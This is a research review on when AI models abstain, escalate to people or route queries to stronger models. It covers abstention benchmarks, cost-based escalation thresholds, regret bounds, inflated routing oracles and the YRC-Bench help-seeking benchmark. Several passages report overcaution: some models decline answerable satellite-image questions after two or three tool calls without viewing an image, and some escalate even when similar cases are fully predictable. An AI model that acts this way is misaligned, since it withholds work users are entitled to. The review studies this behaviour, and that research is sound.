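*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (May 2026) reports that, on robot tasks, more reasoning effort lowered abstention across the GPT-5.4 family and model size made little difference. Li, Zhou and colleagues found a more mixed result in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (June 2026). They gave a raw 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model standard mathematics training, then tested it on AbstentionBench. Recall rose from 38.7% to 45.2% with an ordinary prompt, but fell from 59.5% to 49.9% with a prompt that invited abstention. The effect of training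 evidently depends on the starting model and the prompt.

The newest models have a different problem. *EarthRecord* (November 2026) is a benchmark for agents that study satellite images. Some of its questions don't come with enough evidence to answer them, and the others require either recognising something in the images or computing an answer. The last column below is calculated from the published rates.

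| Model | Abstained, insufficient evidence (of 36 runs) | Abstained, recognition | Abstained, computable | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35 | 4.2% | 0.0% | 80% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 35 | 4.6% | 0.0% | 78% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 36 | 29.7% | 0.4% | 35% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36 | 38.8% | 0.7% | 29% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 33 | 40.2% | 41.4% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

The first five models have nearly the same recall, although GPT-6 Astra declined more than a third of the recognition questions and Claude Opus 5.5 declined almost none. Precision is flawed too, since Gemini 3 Flash gets a perfect score by almost never abstaining.

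*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (October 2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, which they could decline to answer. When the correct answer was among the options, abstention ranged from 0.0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63.0% for ChatGPT Astra. The researchers then replaced the correct answer with a wrong one, so that every model ought to decline. Abstention rose by only 5 percentage points on average, and the rise was statistically significant for just two models. ChatGPT Astra's rate rose by 11.1 points to about 74%. Most of that 74% reflects a general tendency to decline, so recall alone would overstate how well the model recognizes when it should decline.

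### When the label depends on the system

Abstaining on an answerable question counts as an error under the label, but it is still better than guessing if the model would have got the question wrong. On the recognition questions, however, GPT-6 Astra and two related models seem to have given up before finding out whether they could answer. They abstained after a median of two or three tool calls, mostly without viewing an image, whereas they made a median of five to ten calls when they did answer.

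The same label can also be right for one system and wrong for another. Many chatbots search a document collection before they reply, and should abstain if the search doesn't find enough to answer the question. Evaluators often derive the label from a list of passages that annotators marked as relevant. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (October 2026) shows that a good search engine finds passages that contain the answer but aren't on the list, and the chatbot then loses marks for answering correctly. The paper recommends judging the content each system retrieved, and warns against using list-based labels to compare systems with different search engines.

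Training a model to abstain usually sets relative penalties for errors and abstentions, whether or not anyone chose them deliberately. A common scheme gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *TIAR* that this fixes the confidence threshold for answering at 50%, which amounts to penalizing an error twice as much as an abstention, relative to a right answer.

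### Implement or escalate

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju explicitly state the penalty for escalating and apply it to predictions of recorded human decisions. Their four main datasets cover whether guests kept or cancelled hotel bookings, whether a lender approved loan applications, whether readers found Wikipedia comments toxic, and which of two films a user rated higher. A prediction is right if it matches what the person did. They tested eight models from four families.

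Each test is a conversation of two turns. In the first, the model reads a case and makes a prediction with a one-sentence reason. In the second, it sees its own prediction and decides whether to implement it or escalate to a person. (In the narrower sense this is deferring, because the model has already finished its prediction.)

In most runs, the case comes with an accuracy signal, a sentence about how predictable similar cases are. For a loan, the signal might be that the lender approved 91% of applications with a credit score above 700. The figures come from a decision tree, a simple model that splits the data by features such as credit score. With the signal, the researchers can vary the stated accuracy and observe how often each model escalates, regardless of how confident it would have been without the signal.

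They then fit a straight line to each model's escalation rates and find the accuracy at which the line crosses 50%. This is the model's implicit threshold. By the cost rule, an implicit threshold $p^*$ is optimal at a cost ratio of $1/(1-p^*)$:

| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost ratio at which it would be optimal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
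| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A threshold over 100% means that the fitted line is still above 50% at perfect accuracy, so the model would escalate more often than not even if similar cases were completely predictable. The figures are rough because several of the underlying curves don't fall steadily. But the differences between models are large, and neither size nor model family predicts them. A company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would get a much less cautious system without changing any instructions.

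To estimate the models' own confidence, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the signal and looked up which stated accuracy would have produced the same escalation rate. By this measure, models were overconfident in 66% of 304 combinations of model and case type. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%, but its estimates ranged from 38 points too low on some loans to 27 points too high on some Wikipedia comments.

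The main comparison gives the share of decisions that match the cost rule at a ratio of 4, with the signal present throughout:

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Told the cost ratio | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More thinking | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Nobody had told the models how heavily errors counted, so their baseline scores are not really failures. Telling Qwen3.5-9B the ratio barely helped until it could also think at length. When it could think at length but wasn't told the ratio, it predicted better but escalated too rarely.

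Decision accuracy is also a cruder measure than regret. If escalating costs 1 and an error costs 4, implementing a prediction with a 74% chance of being right costs 1.04 on average, only 0.04 more than escalating. Implementing one with a 50% chance costs 2 on average, but decision accuracy counts both as one wrong decision. The table also lacks the scores for always implementing and always escalating, so it is hard to tell how much judgement a model needed to score 62%.

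### Supplying the probability

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of the rule. Each example shows how to read the accuracy from the signal, subtract it from 100% to get the error rate, multiply by the cost ratio, and check whether the result exceeds 1. Training covered three of the four datasets and cost ratios from 2 to 50. The trained model made the right decision 100% of the time in eleven of twelve combinations of dataset and wording, and 98.3% of the time in the twelfth. It was also perfect on the film ratings, which it had not seen in training.

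These scores measure whether a model can read a percentage and do one multiplication, which is a narrower skill than knowing when to ask. The reference policy's advantage over an ordinary system is that it has the accuracy for each type of case, and the signal gives the model this number.

Without the signal, the score fell to 84.7% on hotel bookings and 84.0% on loans. The model still followed the template and did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. Even 84% overstates how well the model estimated accuracy, because the score averages over six cost ratios. A model that wrote "80%" every time would implement at ratios of 2 and 4 and escalate at 8, 10, 20 and 50, regardless of the case. All six decisions would be right for any type of case with a true accuracy between 75% and 87.5%. At a ratio of 4, where the decision is most sensitive to the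 estimate, the trained model scored only 48% to 68%, no better than the untrained model with the signal.

A small model can therefore learn to apply a cost rule almost perfectly from examples. Estimating the probability is a separate skill, which this training did not teach. Most of the remaining difficulty is in that estimate, since an organisation could write the rule in one line of ordinary code.

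### Escalating in the middle of an answer

In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, published in August, Shaikh (2026) considers a small model that can hand a task to a larger one while it is still writing its answer. At each step, the system estimates the probability that the finished answer will be right, using signals such as how evenly the small model's probabilities are spread over possible next words. Shaikh works out how much harm a bad estimate can do.

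Let $L$ be the cost of a wrong final answer, $\gamma$ the cost of escalating, $\kappa$ the cost of each further step, and $q$ the larger model's chance of being right. With $T-t$ steps left and a probability $b$ of success, finishing alone costs $(T-t)\kappa+(1-b)L$ on average. Escalating costs $\gamma+(1-q)L$. Escalation is cheaper when $b$ is below

$$\tau_t=q-\frac{\gamma}{L}+\frac{(T-t)\kappa}{L}.$$

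When the helper is perfect and no steps remain, the threshold reduces to the cost rule. Shaikh calls the threshold myopic because it compares only escalating now with never escalating.

Let $B_t$ be the best possible estimate of success from the signals so far, and $\hat B_t$ the system's actual estimate. At the myopic threshold, the regret from using the actual estimate satisfies

$$\text{regret}\le L\,\mathbb{E}\,|B_t-\hat B_t|.$$

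A wrong estimate causes excess loss only if it falls on the other side of the threshold from the best estimate. The excess loss is then $L$ times the distance from the best estimate to the threshold, which can't exceed $L$ times the error in the estimate. For example, suppose the threshold is 0.75, the best estimate is 0.60 and the system's estimate is 0.80. The system wrongly carries on, and the excess loss is $0.15L$, within the bound of $0.20L$.

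The bound holds however the system arrives at its estimate, provided that costs are fixed and the helper is equally reliable on every case. A stronger assumption, that signals at different steps are independent given the outcome, is needed only for other results, such as the proof that the optimal policy always has a threshold form. Shaikh acknowledges that real text violates this assumption.

The simple bound holds only at the myopic threshold. Other thresholds add an extra term, which can be large. Shaikh gives an example with a threshold of 0.5 where an estimation error of 0.02 produces a regret of 0.26, and withdraws an earlier claim that the simple bound always holds. This limitation matters because the myopic rule is not very good. In his simulation, it escalated 68% of tasks, most of them at the first step, because it ignores the value of waiting for more evidence. Its loss, counting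 both errors and computation, was 0.195 per task, compared with 0.151 for the optimal policy.

Shaikh concludes that calibration matters more than a cleverer decision rule. The bound requires slightly more than calibration, because a system that always reports its average success rate is perfectly calibrated but can't tell a good answer from a bad one. Shaikh notes this and recommends the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, which also penalises uninformative estimates. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, trained models with a reward based on AURC and got a better tradeoff between risk and coverage than with a reward for calibration.

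The bound also leaves out the quality of the signals. Shaikh simulated cases in which some failures produced the same signals as successes. When 30% of failures did so, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. He attributes this to miscalibration, but recalibrating would probably recover little of the lost accuracy. In the simulation, 60% of answers are right, and the failures that look like successes make up another 12% of cases. A perfectly calibrated system would therefore give everything that looks like a success a probability of about 0.83, which is above the final threshold of 0.75, so it would still keep these failures. The loss comes from information missing from the signals, and regret against $B_t$ doesn't include it.

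Shaikh's one test on real models used the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder on 257 short programming tasks. The small model solved 62.3% of them and the large one 80.9%. The large model solved 96% of the tasks the small one solved but only 56% of those it failed, so the assumption that the helper is equally reliable in both cases did not hold. A hindsight oracle that escalated exactly the right tasks would solve only 83.3%.

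The estimate of success became more informative as the answer progressed, with AUROC rising from 0.51 to 0.76. A policy of escalating as soon as the estimate fell below 0.5 handed over 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through the answer, and solved 74.7% overall. Handing over the same share at random would solve about 69% on average, so the policy achieved roughly 40% of the improvement over random that was possible with hindsight. Waiting for the complete answer before deciding gave about the same accuracy but generated 43% more tokens.

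Shaikh describes the total as about the same computation as running the small model alone. That counts tokens from both models equally, although the larger model has almost five times as many parameters. The test also used a constant threshold rather than the optimal policy. It didn't measure whether the policy's advantage shrinks as calibration gets worse, which is the prediction most closely tied to the regret bound.

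## Choosing which model to call, and how the oracle gets inflated

When the helper is another language model, researchers call the help-seeking policy a router. A router sends each query to one model from a pool, for example a cheap model for easy queries and an expensive one for the rest. Most routers choose based on the query alone, before any model has replied.

The usual oracle for a router credits a query if any model in the pool answered it correctly. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a model can get a question right once and wrong the next time. Because the oracle selects answers in hindsight, it also credits those that were right by luck, a weakness the oracle for classifiers lacks.

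### The gap in two large comparisons

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouterBench*, compared ten routing methods on 21 datasets and 33 models. One pool has 20 small models of about 7 billion parameters, and the other has 13 flagship models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Routers learned from 70% of the queries and faced the other 30%, with five different random splits. Average accuracy across datasets was:

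| Policy | Small models | Flagship models |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 48.8% | 53.5% |
| Best single model for everything | 68.0% | 66.0% |
| Best router | 71.9% | 68.6% |
| Best single model for each dataset | 73.1% | 69.2% |
| Oracle | 91.6% | 85.7% |

The best routers achieved only 17% and 13% of the oracle's improvement over the best single model. They also did slightly worse than a policy that uses one fixed model per dataset, which suggests that they had mostly learned to distinguish broad subjects such as mathematics and code. The automatic router of OpenRouter, a commercial service that sells access to many models, scored 49.7% on the nine datasets it could run, while always calling GPT-5 would have scored 65.6%.

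Li and colleagues attribute much of the gap to queries that only one or a few models answer correctly. On the 12% of small-model test queries that at most three of the 20 models answered correctly, two of the leading routers chose a correct model less than 25% of the time. Random choice would be correct at most 15% of the time, so the routers had some ability to find a correct model, but not much.

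When only one model answers a question correctly, its answer can also be a guess. GPQA, one of the datasets, has difficult science questions with four options each. The best small model got 59% of them right and the oracle got 97%. But if 20 models guessed independently at random, at least one would be right on 99.7% of the questions. The oracle's 97% is therefore poor evidence that the models know different things. The benchmark has only one response per model and query, which isn't enough to separate knowledge from luck.

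### The routing plateau

*The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) tested 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. Each method received the query as a list of numbers from one of six text encoders. The results below are averages over the encoders. A query counts as hard if at most three models or 30% of the pool, whichever is larger, answer it correctly.

| Benchmark | Models in pool | Best method | Gap to oracle (points) | Share of gap from hard queries |
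|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouterBench | 11 | 80.4% | 11.3 | 64% |
| R2-Bench | 10 | 82.1% | 12.7 | 68% |
| CARROT/SPROUT | 13 | 86.9% | 11.1 | 53% |
| Nine-by-30k | 9 | 68.4% | 14.3 | 65% |
| EmbedLLM | 112 | 67.5% | 30.5 | 81% |

Even the best combinations of method and encoder were 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle. The top five methods differed by only 0.22 points on average. One of them was a simple nearest-neighbour method, which looks up similar training queries and picks the model that did best on them.

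Lu and colleagues attribute the plateau to routers failing to predict which model will be right on a particular query. The routers they examined chose models in nearly the same proportions on hard queries as on all queries, and strongly favoured whichever model was best overall. Two good routers could disagree on as many as 70% of queries and still have almost equal accuracy, because the queries that only one of them got right were split about evenly between the two.

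Eight methods gained only 1.24 points on average from about thirteen times as many training queries, a larger encoder and fine-tuning of the whole router, and were still 13.3 points below the oracle. The nearest-neighbour method matched their average with the same data and encoder but no fine-tuning. The researchers conclude that the query alone may not contain enough information, and suggest letting routers see part of a model's answer. Shaikh's coding test supports this suggestion, since his estimate of success was close to chance at the start of an answer and much better by the end.

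### One choice or any correct answer

Some of the gap would remain even if a router could predict perfectly. Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, separates two quantities that the usual oracle mixes together. Let $p_m$ be the probability that model $m$ answers a given query correctly. A router that commits to one model before seeing a response can succeed with probability at most

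$$R=\max_m p_m.$$

This is the single-choice ceiling. The any-correct oracle instead succeeds whenever at least one model does. If the models generate their answers independently, the probability of that is

$$U=1-\prod_m(1-p_m).$$

Suppose ten models each have an independent 0.1 chance of answering a query correctly. Any choice of model succeeds with probability 0.1, so $R=0.1$, but the probability that at least one model is correct is $U=1-0.9^{10}=0.651$. A router that knew all ten probabilities exactly would still appear to be 55 percentage points below the oracle.

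Chen calls the difference $U-R$ the premium. When the models' answers are independent, the premium is the probability that the best model fails multiplied by the probability that at least one other model succeeds. In the example, the premium is $0.9\times0.613=0.551$.

The individual probabilities don't determine the any-correct rate unless it is also known how the models' successes go together. In general they only limit it to the range

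$$\max_m p_m\;\le\;U\;\le\;\min\Big(1,\sum_m p_m\Big).$$

The lower limit holds because at least one model succeeds whenever the best one does. The upper limit holds because the chance that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their separate chances.

To show that both limits are attainable, Chen uses a circle of circumference 1 and a random point on it. Each model gets an arc of length $p_m$ and succeeds when the point falls on its arc. If all arcs start at the same place, the shorter ones lie inside the longest, and the any-correct rate equals $\max p_m$. If the arcs lie end to end, they cover a length of $\sum p_m$, or the whole circle when the sum is at least 1. Choosing between these two arrangements at random, with suitable odds, gives any value in between. For the ten models, the any-correct rate could be anything from 0.1 to 1.

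Independence is the right assumption when each model generates its answer separately, even if the models share weaknesses. A query that is hard for all of them has a low $p_m$ for every model, and independence applies only to the randomness left once those probabilities are fixed.

To measure the premium, Chen used 30 stored responses to each query from each of 11 open models:

| Benchmark | Single-choice ceiling | Any-correct rate | Premium (points) | Possible range | Queries with a premium |
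|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 99.0% | 99.4% | 0.37 | 0–0.47 | 13 of 500 |
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 87.7% | 91.3% | 3.54 | 0–4.79 | 113 of 500 |
| GPQA-Diamond, science | 82.7% | 87.8% | 5.10 | 0–7.74 | 73 of 198 |

The any-correct rates and premiums assume that the models' successes are independent, and the range covers every possible dependence between them. Among queries with a premium, the average premium was 14 to 16 points on each of the three benchmarks. GPQA-Diamond has the largest overall premium because, on more of its queries, no model always succeeds but several sometimes do.

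The premium also makes percentages of the oracle gap misleading. On MATH-500, a router with 80% accuracy would be 11.3 points below the any-correct rate, and the premium would make up 31% of that gap. At 85% accuracy, the gap would be 6.3 points and the premium would make up 57% of it. As a router improves, the premium, which no single choice can close, becomes a larger share of the remaining gap.

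A larger pool doesn't always have a larger premium. Two models that each succeed half the time have a premium of 0.25, and adding a third that always succeeds reduces it to zero. *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (Chen, 2026) studied a pool of three models, two of them reasoning models with 96.1% accuracy. The premium was only 0.2 to 0.6 points for every combination of two or three models. Asking one reasoning model three times produced at least one right answer about as often as asking all three models once, so almost all of the benefit came from extra attempts rather than different abilities.

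### The optimizer's curse

The single-choice ceiling is hard to measure because nobody knows the true probabilities. The obvious method is to ask each model several times, average its results on each query, and take the highest average. This estimate comes out too high because the highest average tends to belong to a model that was lucky. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, published in June, work out its size for routing. Suppose that $L$ models have the same true average $\mu$ on a query, and that single responses have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The average of $G$ responses then has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt G$. The largest of $L$ independent normal variables is roughly $\sqrt{2\log L}$ standard deviations above the mean, where the logarithm is natural. The estimated ceiling is therefore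 about

$$\mu+\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\log L}{G}},$$

although the true ceiling is $\mu$. Four times as many responses halve the bias, while more models increase it slowly. For 21 models that each have an even chance of success, with ten responses each, the formula gives a bias of 0.39. The exact figure is 0.29, because the approximation is loose for so few models. Either way, the estimate would suggest that a router could get about 80% of such queries right, when no choice of model does better than 50%.

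On real benchmarks the bias is much smaller, since most models either nearly always or nearly never solve a given query. Fowler and colleagues collected ten responses per query from 21 models on 16 benchmarks and found that the bias inflated accuracy by 1.2% on average and by up to 8.7%. These percentages seem to be relative. The largest difference they list is on the programming benchmark BigCodeBench, where correcting for the bias lowers the oracle's accuracy from 53.6% to 49.1%, a drop of 4.5 points.

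They offer two corrections. One is to extrapolate by calculating the biased estimate with different numbers of responses, $G$, fitting the curve $\alpha+\beta G^{-\lambda}$, and taking $\alpha$, the value the curve approaches as $G$ grows. In their simulations, this curve fit reliably only with about 50 responses or more. With ten, they used a more flexible curve with up to five parameters, which is a lot to fit to ten points.

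The other correction fits a statistical model to all the responses together. It gives each query a difficulty and a topic, and each language model an aptitude for each topic. A small neural network turns these into a probability of success. The ceiling is the highest estimated probability for each query, averaged over all queries. A lucky streak on one query has less influence because the estimate also draws on similar queries. But the statistical model can also underestimate a language model's real but unusual strength. Fowler and colleagues checked both corrections on simulated data with known answers.

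After correction, their oracle scored 88.8% on average, compared with 82.4% for the best single model on each benchmark. They describe such gains as achievable today with existing models. The plateau makes this doubtful, because the corrected oracle still picks the model most likely to succeed on each query, and none of the 21 routing methods came close to predicting which model that is. The paper's subtitle, "Benchmarks Miss 82% of Model Performance", is based on an even more generous oracle, which takes ten answers from each of the 21 models and assumes that a free and perfect judge picks a correct one. This oracle costs about 55 times as much as the best single model.

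### Why the premium and the bias are different

The premium is a difference between two true quantities: the success rate of one well-chosen attempt and that of many attempts checked afterwards. The optimizer's curse is an error in estimating the first of these. More data removes the error but not the premium. The expected estimates for the ten models with a 0.1 chance of success show this:

| Responses per model | Estimated single-choice ceiling | Estimated any-correct rate | Estimated premium |
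|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.651 | 0.651 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.261 | 0.651 | 0.390 |
| 100 | about 0.15 | 0.651 | about 0.50 |
| Unlimited | 0.100 | 0.651 | 0.551 |

With one response per model, every estimated probability is 0 or 1, so the two estimates are always equal. LLMRouterBench has only one response per model, so its oracle scores can't be split into ceiling and premium.

The bias also makes the premium look too small. It raises the estimated ceiling but leaves the any-correct estimate unchanged on average, which narrows the difference between them. Chen proves this for independent responses. Consistent with this result, the measured premium on MATH-500 rose from 0 with one response per model to 2.4 points with five and 3.5 with all 30.

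Lu and colleagues tested whether luck could explain the plateau. They asked each of the nine models in Nine-by-30k ten times per query and counted a model as correct if most of its answers were right. The oracle's accuracy fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, so luck in single responses seems to explain little of the 14-point gap.

The majority rule corrects only part of the inflation. It treats a model that succeeds 60% of the time as if it always succeeded, and an oracle over many models can still select one that reached a majority by luck. If nine models each had a 0.4 chance of success, there would be about an 80% chance that at least one got six or more of its ten answers right. Each model's average success rate, which can be calculated from the same ten responses, is a better starting point for estimating the ceiling.

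### Requiring a second success

In October, *Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-Time Versatility of LLMs* (Štefánik, Kadlčík and colleagues, 2026) introduced a simpler check. The options are three ways of running a single model, which can answer directly, reason in writing first, or follow a "program" that skips some of its layers or runs some twice. An ordinary hindsight oracle over these options scored 81.6% on the MMLU exam questions, averaged over seven models, compared with 71.2% for the best selection rule.

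The researchers warn that hindsight is especially unreliable when there are many options to search. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles they converted to text, two thirds of the programs that had seemed to work failed when the answer options appeared in a different order. Their "transferable oracle" therefore runs each option twice, independently, and counts a success only if both runs are correct.

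An option with success probability $p$ passes this test with probability $p^2$. For the ten models at 0.1, at least one passes with probability $1-0.99^{10}=0.096$, close to the true ceiling of 0.1. Štefánik and colleagues call the measure a conservative floor because it penalises a good but variable option twice, so a single option that succeeds 80% of the time scores 0.64.

With several options, the score can also be too high. If ten independent options each succeed half the time, the probability that at least one passes both runs is 0.94, even though the best choice succeeds only half the time. The second run removes most one-off luck when success is rare, but it doesn't make the score a guaranteed lower or upper bound.

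### Scoring a decision to call a stronger model

The right reference depends on what information the system has when it decides. Suppose a small model has a 0.6 chance of answering a query correctly and a larger one has a 0.8 chance, independently. A router that has only the query can reach at most 0.8, by calling the larger model. A system that gets the small model's answer first, and calls the larger model only if that answer is wrong, can reach $0.6+0.4\times0.8=0.92$, which equals the any-correct rate. The any-correct oracle is therefore a legitimate hindsight reference for the second system, though matching it requires perfect recognition of wrong answers. For the router, 0.12 of the apparent gap to this oracle is premium, because the router cannot exceed 0.8.

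If calls have a price, the single-choice reference is the model with the lowest expected total cost, including the call and the possible error. The optimizer's curse then affects prices too, because a naive oracle also selects responses that happened to be cheap. In Fowler and colleagues' data, this bias was larger than the bias in accuracy. The naive oracle's average cost was about a third below the corrected figure, so a router compared with it would look more wasteful than it is.

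The curse is weaker when choosing between only two models. If every model has a 50% chance of success on each query, estimating the ceiling from ten responses per model inflates it by about 9 percentage points with two models and 29 with 21. An evaluator can avoid this upward bias by using half of the responses to choose the better model and the other half to score it. But this tends to underestimate the ceiling, because the choice will sometimes be wrong.

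Chen's method for scoring a router requires repeated responses from every model on every test query, including models that the router didn't call. The evaluator averages each model's results on each query, then uses those averages to calculate and report the router's expected accuracy, the single-choice ceiling and the any-correct rate. When many repeated runs are impractical, as with long agent tasks, the evaluator can use a check based on the transferable oracle that needs only two runs per model. It counts a call to the stronger model as clearly worthwhile only if the small model fails twice and the stronger one succeeds twice. This misses many calls that would help on average, but it keeps a single lucky answer from counting as a missed opportunity.

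## YRC-Bench and an oracle trained on the test itself

A router chooses a model once per query, but a robot or game-playing agent can hand control to a helper at any step and take it back later, and each choice changes the situations it meets afterwards. *YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark for this sequential problem, called learning to yield and request control. A weaker agent, the novice, has mastered a set of training tasks. At test time it faces unfamiliar tasks alongside an expert it never met in training. At every step, a help-seeking policy decides which of the two acts. It receives the current state and the novice's internal features, but no information about how the expert makes decisions.

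In such tasks, a list of the novice's errors isn't enough to identify the best moments to ask for help. Suppose that finishing a maze is worth 10 points, the shortest route takes 10 steps, and each step of expert control deducts 0.5 points. Left alone, the novice takes a wrong turn at step 3 and never recovers, so steps 3 to 10 are all mistakes. An oracle that asked for help at every mistake would lose 4 points and score 6. But if the novice knows the rest of the route, one step of help at step 3 prevents the later mistakes, and the score is 9.5. Trying every possible division of control between novice and expert isn't practical either, since a task of only 20 steps has more than a million of them.

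### The price of a step

On each step that the expert controls, the reward is

$$r_t=R(s_t,a_t)-\alpha\bar R,$$

where $R(s_t,a_t)$ is the task's own reward for action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $\bar R$ is the expert's average reward per step on the test tasks. When the novice acts, there is no deduction. (The formula in Danesh and colleagues' preprint, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, omits this condition, but the text describes the deduction as the cost of querying the expert.) The user sets $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. In the maze, the expert earns 10 points in 10 steps, so $\bar R=1$ and a price of 0.5 means $\alpha=0.5$. At $\alpha=1$, leaving the whole task to the expert earns about zero on average.

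Users will value the expert's time differently, so the benchmark uses six values of $\alpha$, evenly spaced from 1/6 to 1. It plots the average return against $\alpha$ and takes the area under the curve. Never asking gives a flat line, while always asking gives a line that falls to zero. With these six values, always asking has a larger area than never asking whenever the novice alone earns less than 5/12, or about 42%, of the expert's return. Like the area under a risk-coverage curve, this area includes settings that a particular user may never need.

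### Training the oracle

The oracle is a neural network that learns by trial and error when to yield control. Danesh and colleagues train it with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using the real expert and tasks from the test distribution. They then score it on further tasks from the same distribution. Its training therefore reflects the test conditions but not the outcome of each test task. Unlike the any-correct oracle for routers, it has to decide at every step before the result is available.

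Many benchmarks use human decisions as the reference. Danesh and colleagues expected these to set too low a standard here, because people struggle to tell exactly when an AI agent needs help. The *Skyline* documentation page for duo-ai, a later software library, explains that agents may not perceive the world as people do, so a situation that looks easy to a person may be hard for an agent, and vice versa. This is plausible, but the preprint doesn't test it with human judges. A trained oracle also takes few resources to run if the test environment is a simulator in which a policy can practise.

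### Nineteen environments

The preprint reports results in 19 environments from three families. Three are small grid worlds from MiniGrid, where the novice might train on a 5 × 5 grid and be tested on an 8 × 8 one. Eleven are Procgen video games, with easy levels for training and hard ones for testing. The other five are CLIPort tasks, in which a simulated robot arm handles objects with new shapes and colors.

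Danesh and colleagues count 23 methods and more than 2,600 policies. The 23 appear to include seven versions of the oracle with different inputs and four simple rules, such as always asking. That leaves five rules that ask when the novice's confidence falls below a threshold, and seven versions of Deep SVDD, a method for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Multiplying 23 methods by 19 environments and six penalties for asking gives 2,622, which fits the stated total.

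A method that isn't an oracle has to choose its threshold without access to the test. Danesh and colleagues do this by simulating the test on the training tasks. A deliberately weakened copy of the novice stands in for the novice, and the real novice, which has mastered these tasks, stands in for the expert. For the test, they use the threshold that did best in the simulation.

No method dominated, and even the most successful ones came first in only 3 of the 19 environments. Asking at random did surprisingly well, beating more sophisticated methods in several environments. The rehearsal had tuned its probability of asking, so it could get the frequency of requests right, though not their timing. In those environments, the other methods evidently gained little by choosing when to ask. Confidence thresholds did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 environments.

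A large gap remained between the oracle and the other methods, especially on the five robot tasks, where even the weakest version of the oracle beat every other method. Its lead was smallest, at 14%, on packing pairs of objects into boxes, where it scored 0.83 and the best alternative scored 0.73. On the other four tasks, it led by 21% to 40%. Some methods came close to the oracle in three environments, two of them grid worlds.

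### Swapping in oracle parts

To find the cause of the gap, Danesh and colleagues split each method into a proposer, which generates candidate policies, and a validator, which picks one of them. For a confidence threshold, the proposer lists 11 possible thresholds and the validator is the rehearsal. They took the best method in each environment and replaced one part at a time:

| Part replaced | What the oracle version does | Effect |
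|---|---|---|
| Validator | tests every candidate with the real expert on test tasks | little change, except in two Procgen games |
| Proposer | supplies neural networks trained with the real expert on test tasks | large gains in 10 of 19 environments |

The YRC-Bench paper concludes that current methods are limited mainly by the simplicity of the policies they consider. The validator result supports part of this. Even a threshold chosen with full access to the test usually did little better than the one from the rehearsal, so a better choice from the same list wouldn't close the gap.

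But the oracle proposer's policies are more flexible and have also learned from the test conditions, so the swap doesn't show how much a flexible policy would gain if it could train only in rehearsal. The benchmark's software supports that experiment, but the preprint leaves it for future work.

The results may also overstate how well the rehearsal works. Danesh and colleagues excluded environments where they couldn't make the weakened novice resemble the real one closely enough. They say the rehearsal performed poorly in many of those. In a new application, choosing the right candidate could be a bigger problem than these 19 environments suggest.

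### Whether the oracle is an upper bound

Danesh and colleagues describe the oracle as near-optimal and as a feasible upper bound. Strictly speaking, the expected score of any policy that can run is a lower bound on the best possible score. Reinforcement learning can produce a mediocre policy, and the benchmark doesn't measure how far its oracle falls short of the best.

The oracle's results don't establish that it is optimal. The novice computes its internal features from the raw observation, so a network that sees the raw observation has at least as much information as one that sees only the features. Yet raw observations gave a consistent improvement in only 15 of the 19 environments. In the other four, either they added nothing useful or training failed to use them. In a grid world with a locked door, a simple confidence threshold matched the trained network, which could mean that both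 were optimal or that both fell equally short. For small mazes with a known layout, dynamic programming could settle the question by working backwards from the end of the task to find the best division of control.

The gap can also make a system look worse than it should. The oracle can learn during training which of its weaknesses the expert shares, but a policy with no prior exposure to the expert lacks this information. The measured gap may therefore overstate how much a system could improve under the benchmark's rules, even if it understates the distance to the best possible policy. A small gap also doesn't guarantee safety, because the score averages fatal mistakes, such as stepping into lava, with everything else. Guaranteeing that a system avoids irreversible errors requires a different kind of analysis.

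### Simulated experts and real supervisors

The simulated experts are close to ideal. In the grid worlds and video games, they trained on the test tasks until they stopped improving. In the robot tasks, they are hand-written programs designed to succeed. They respond immediately and can take over for a single step. The reward includes no penalty for switching, so ten one-step handovers reduce it by the same amount as one ten-step handover, though a person would find the ten handovers much more disruptive. The penalty for using the expert also stays fixed during a task, even if several systems need the same supervisor.

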